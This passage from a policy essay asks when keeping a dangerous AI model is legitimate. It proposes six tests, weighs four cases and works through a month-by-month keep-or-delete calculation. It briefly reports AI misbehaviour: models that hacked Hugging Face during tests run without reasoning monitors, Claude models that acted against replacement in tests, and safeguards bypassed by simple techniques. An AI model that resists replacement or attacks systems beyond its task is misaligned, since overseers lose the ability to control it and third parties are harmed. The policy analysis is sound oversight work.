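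The annex could go to a regulator whose staff have security clearance. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that developers share details of a system's abilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment begins. An outside reviewer could read both columns and publish a signed opinion on whether the public one was misleading, as METR did informally with Anthropic's "factor of 2". The reviewer would need access to the login records and project logs.

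The company could publish a hash of the annex so that later tampering can be detected. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing the file almost certainly produces a different string. An inspector who opened the annex two years later could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody had rewritten the annex. The file fingerprints in the table are hashes of the weights. An inspector could use them to check that a stored model was the declared one, but they would not reveal an undeclared copy.

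An office that held every developer's annex would be an obvious target for spies. The most sensitive entries could stay on the company's premises, where officials would read them, while the office kept only their hashes. Each entry could also have a release date. For example, a weakness might become public 90 days after it was repaired, and the storage sites might become public once the company had deleted the model.

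## When is it legitimate to keep a dangerous model?

A reader who has a company's full declaration still needs a standard for deciding whether the company should have the model. The disputes over mines, germs, whales and smallpox suggest six questions. Each has opponents, some with good reasons.

### Six questions

One test is whether the holder has a specific defensive use for the model. Goose (2005), speaking for the landmine campaigners, told members of the mine treaty that the number of mines a state kept mattered less than why it kept them and what it did with them. Seventy members then held over 250,000 mines, and only 15 had so far reported using any up in the previous year. Goose said that a state abuses the exception if it keeps mines and uses none of them for the permitted purposes. A purpose such as "testing the filters on our next release" can be checked against a model's access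 logs, whereas "safety research" is too vague to check. Defence planners can't name next year's threat, but that is a weak reason to keep a model with no specific use, because by next year they will usually have a newer one to use against that threat.

One test is whether something less dangerous would do. Bijl and colleagues count it against a biological laboratory if it uses high-risk germs where safer alternatives exist. Researchers may reply that they can't know whether a weaker model, a simulation or supervised access is good enough until they have compared it with the dangerous model. That is a fair reason to run the comparison once, but not to keep the model without making that comparison.

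One test is whether the model is kept on a larger scale or for longer than its use requires. This mostly depends on how many people have access, how many hours they use it and how many months it is kept. A reviewer can compare what the holder planned with what it did, as the International Court of Justice did in its whaling case. Many engineers would reject this limit, because people often discover a tool's best uses by accident, after many people have tried it. Similarly, Anthropic found the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview only once its staff were using the model every day.

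People disagree about how much security is enough for a dangerous model. In April 2026 outsiders got into the restricted Mythos Preview, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). They reportedly did not use it for attacks. Some security specialists doubt that any company can keep out a determined foreign government. If they are right, no holder can honestly say without qualification that its model is secure, and the remaining risk has to be weighed against the benefit of keeping the model.

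Someone without a stake in the outcome should review the case for keeping a dangerous model, because a developer or ministry that wants to keep one will tend to find reasons for doing so. Governments have long resisted outside review of biological laboratories, and Bijl and colleagues expect objections about sovereignty, espionage and the competitiveness of biotechnology firms. AI companies could raise the same objections about espionage and competitiveness. These are reasons to choose reviewers carefully and give them security clearance, but they don't make a developer or ministry a better judge of its own case.

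Finally, does the permission end unless somebody renews it? The smallpox collections have survived for decades partly because they are kept by default until everyone agrees to destroy them. Anthropic would probably reject an end date for many of its models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons were that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement, that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones and, most speculatively, that the models might have interests that matter morally.

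Letting permission to run a model expire while keeping its file in offline storage would address most of these concerns. But someone could still steal the file. For a truly dangerous model, Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is also in tension with its May 2025 policy of deleting weights it cannot secure.

Averaging a laboratory's grades, as Bijl and colleagues would, works badly here because excellent security does not make up for having no use for the model. A holder that fails either of the first two questions should give up the model. One that fails any of the others could get a short deadline to fix the problem.

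### Four cases

| | Helpful-only version for red-teaming | Small model organism | Unreleased model that can attack networks, used to patch software | State's secret copy, "for defence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific use | Yes, during tests | Yes | Yes | Not as stated |
| Safer substitute | For some tests | It is the substitute | Few, until open-weight models catch up | Unknown |
| Size and time | Often fails between tests | Easy to satisfy | Hard, since access tends to grow | Unknown |
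| Security | Needs constant monitoring | An isolated machine will do | Needs the best available | Perhaps strong, but outsiders can't tell |
| Review | Outside reviewer | Local committee | Outside reviewer | None that outsiders know of |
| End | After each round of tests | End of the project | When the risk exceeds the benefit | None stated |
| Answer | Keep for the tests | Keep | Keep for some months | Do not keep on these terms |

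Red-teamers may need a model that doesn't refuse, so keeping the helpful-only version is legitimate while they are using it, but it should still be monitored. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 showed the danger of running such tests carelessly. Its models, mainly an internal research model, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the developer had not been running its usual monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

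OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model, which is legitimate while investigators need them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the alignment problems behind the incident. A red-teamer might want to keep a helpful-only model between rounds of testing, so that each release faces the same attacker and the results are comparable. A reviewer worried about drift would delete it and let the developer train another for the next round. Deletion seems better for most such models, unless the red-teamers can show that comparisons depend on the exact copy.

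Small model organisms are the easiest case. Outside review of every half-billion-parameter model that gives bad medical advice would waste the reviewers' time. Regulators could exempt small models from individual review, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts some very small laboratories from declaration. The disagreement would be over the threshold. Size is easy to measure, but a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses could do more harm than a much larger one that lies on cue, so the exemption should probably exclude a few subjects whatever the model's size.

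Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to give defenders a head start, is the nearest real example of the third case. About five months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the Zhipu model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

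Once GLM-5.3 was available to download, defenders had a substitute for at least some of the work. This weakened both the case for keeping Mythos Preview and the reason to fear its theft. People could also disagree about how much good the patches did, because a patch helps attackers as well as defenders until users install it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone impressed by the 10,000 flaws that defenders found with Mythos Preview could reasonably give more organisations access to speed up repairs, while someone more worried about leaks could reasonably give access to fewer.

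### A government's copy

A state that secretly keeps such a model "for defence" does not meet the standard for legitimacy because it discloses too little. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos, though it was unclear how. Other organisations with access were mostly searching their own systems for flaws. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use the model through AISI, so an arrangement for evaluating models has also given an intelligence service access to one.

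Later, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model, but it was not clear whether they took part in active operations. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that the agency broke a promise to use Mythos only defensively, because the terms on which it received the model are not public.

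American rules on software flaws offer a partial remedy. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter the White House published in 2017, sets out how officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Disclosure is the default, according to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group. Officials can instead "temporarily restrict" knowledge of the flaw so that spies or police can use it, in the words of Rob Joyce, a White House official quoted in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The National Security Council manages the process and must write a yearly report with an unclassified summary.

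The charter deals with individual flaws, but a state that keeps a model can use it to keep finding more. The charter also leaves the decision whether to disclose a flaw to the government that might exploit it. A government could make a much better case for keeping its copy by naming a task, such as searching its own networks, and sending every flaw the model finds through the disclosure process. It could also let judges or legislators with security clearance read the logs, and set a date when the permission ends.

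People could still reasonably disagree about whether legislators from the governing party have a stake in the answer. Many officials would also argue that revealing even the existence of a copy helps the enemy. That argument would be stronger if governments had a better record of keeping such things safe. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the charter appeared amid concern over classified hacking tools that others had used in large attacks in the US and abroad after the government lost control of them. In any case, a government that wants a model for attack should seek permission for that use rather than rely on an exemption for defensive research.

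### When does deletion become the better choice?

A thief gains most from a stolen model while nobody can download an equivalent. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the length of that period for Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The estimate depends on the tests used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that the gap was still about the same.

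The following example uses a gap of seven months, but all the other numbers are invented. Suppose patching flaws found with an unreleased model prevents $50 million of damage in the first month. The benefit then falls by $10 million a month, because the model finds the easiest flaws first and defenders can do more of the work with free models. Each month there is a 2% chance that somebody steals the weights. A stolen copy would add $200 million of damage for every month left until an equivalent is free to download.

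The company should keep the model for another month if

*B* > *p* × *h* × *m*

where *B* is that month's benefit, *p* the chance of theft, *h* the damage a stolen copy adds per month, and *m* the number of months left. A theft at the start of the first month would add 7 × $200 million, or $1.4 billion. A 2% chance of losing $1.4 billion is equivalent to an expected loss of $28 million.

| Month | Benefit from patches ($m) | Harm a theft would add ($m) | Expected harm at 2% ($m) | Net benefit ($m) |
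|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,400 | 28 | +22 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,200 | 24 | +16 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 20 | +10 |
| 4 | 20 | 800 | 16 | +4 |
| 5 | 10 | 600 | 12 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 | 8 | −8 |
| 7 | 0 | 200 | 4 | −4 |

With these numbers, the company should delete the model after four months, when the total net benefit is $52 million. Keeping it for all seven months would reduce the total to $38 million. The shrinking harm is a reason to keep the model, and deletion is better only because the benefit shrinks faster. If the patches kept preventing $50 million of damage a month, the company should keep the model for all seven months.

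The result also depends on the chance of theft, which nobody knows well. At 4% a month, the expected harm in the first month is $56 million, and the company should not keep the model even for that month. If open-weight models caught up in six months instead of seven and nothing else changed, deletion would be better only after five months, because a thief would gain less. In practice, a faster catch-up would probably also reduce the benefit of keeping the model sooner.

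The sum leaves out accidents and misuse by staff, either of which would strengthen the case for deletion. It also counts benefits and harms equally, whoever receives them. A company gets credit and customers from the patches, while strangers would suffer most of the damage from a theft, so the company's own calculation is likely to favour keeping the model. An outside reviewer should at least choose the value of *p*.

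### Harms that do not shrink

This method is unsuitable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A thief who used the model to learn how to make a dangerous virus would still have the instructions after the model was obsolete. Software makers can sometimes release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer.

It also doesn't help that open-weight models are catching up in biology. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind two leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks, and refused none of the risky ones it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the formula, a theft adds no harm once anyone can download an equivalent model. But the formula would then leave out the danger to the public from the downloadable model, even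 though the public would be in more danger than before.

When the possible harm is very large, the answer also depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the monthly chance of theft is still 2%, and a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. The expected harm is $200 million a month, four times the best monthly benefit in the example. If the thief's chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $20 million a month, and the company should keep the model for at least three months. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth. The scientists who argued over the bird-flu experiments disagreed by a far larger factor about the risk from a laboratory, even though they could visit it.

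It would be safer to presume that a dangerous model should be deleted unless its holder can show that the work could not be done with a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The expected harm also grows with every month the model exists, so a long permission is much harder to justify than a short one.

### Should there be any exemption at all?

Some campaigners would answer that no exemption should exist because every one will be abused. Goose called the exception that lets members keep live mines for training the most notable one in a treaty "remarkably free of exceptions or loopholes", and said that New Zealand and Norway also questioned the need to keep any. By then 68 members had decided to keep none.

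One advantage of a complete ban is that inspectors who find a forbidden item don't have to establish what it is for. Another is that holders have no exemption to stretch gradually. The Soviet Union's claim that its work was defensive would have been a less useful cover story if the biological weapons treaty had allowed no defensive work with dangerous germs. The case for a complete ban is even stronger for AI, because a company can truthfully describe much of its ordinary use of a model as research.

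Not every holder abuses its exemption. Members of the mine treaty now keep about 110,000 mines for training, less than half the number Goose counted in 2005, and most of the plausible abuse consists of mines sitting unused in warehouses. No nerve agent is publicly known to have gone missing from a research site under regular inspection. Abolishing the exemptions would have ended the idle stocks, at least on paper, but also stopped some useful training and tests of protective equipment.

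A ban without exemptions also makes little sense for AI while the capability remains legal. If the law stopped AISI from running a model with its filters off, the developer could still use the model internally, and the public would know less about what it could do. An absolute ban would have to cover everybody, including the developer.

The campaigners' argument is most convincing for models that could do irreversible harm and have good substitutes. A model trained to design pathogens, just to see whether auditors can detect the training, would be a good candidate for a flat ban. Researchers could test the auditors on a model with a harmless hidden aim instead, as Marks and colleagues did.

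### Do limits bind only the honest?

Another objection is that careful holders will obey these limits while thieves, hostile governments and careless companies ignore them. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were improving the hacking skills of their open-weight models while some American ones slowed their releases. In 2025, before Mythos, *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, complained that a model one company considers too dangerous to release openly "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation".

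Later results support the objection. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public in November, performed about as well on three new hacking ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Restricting access to Mythos 5 now does much less to keep that level of ability from attackers.

However, honest developers often have the most dangerous models, which makes them worth stealing from. A stolen model could put an attacker several months ahead of anyone relying on free models. The accidents of July 2026 also happened to organisations that were testing models for safety, and better limits on their own work could have prevented some of them. Rules for honest developers could therefore help prevent both thefts and accidents, even if dishonest holders ignore them.

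Even Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that in August the company was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By mid-September, however, the US government's AI testing centre was assessing the model as an open-weight model. Companies that would refuse a permanent restriction may therefore accept a short one.

Under the six questions, a developer also doesn't have to give up its model while others catch up, provided it has a specific use for the model and no adequate substitute. Once an equivalent is free to download, there is little reason to restrict the old one. The developer does have to pay for security and review, and sometimes accept delays. In August, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it checked its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, a delay its competitors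 were under no obligation to match.
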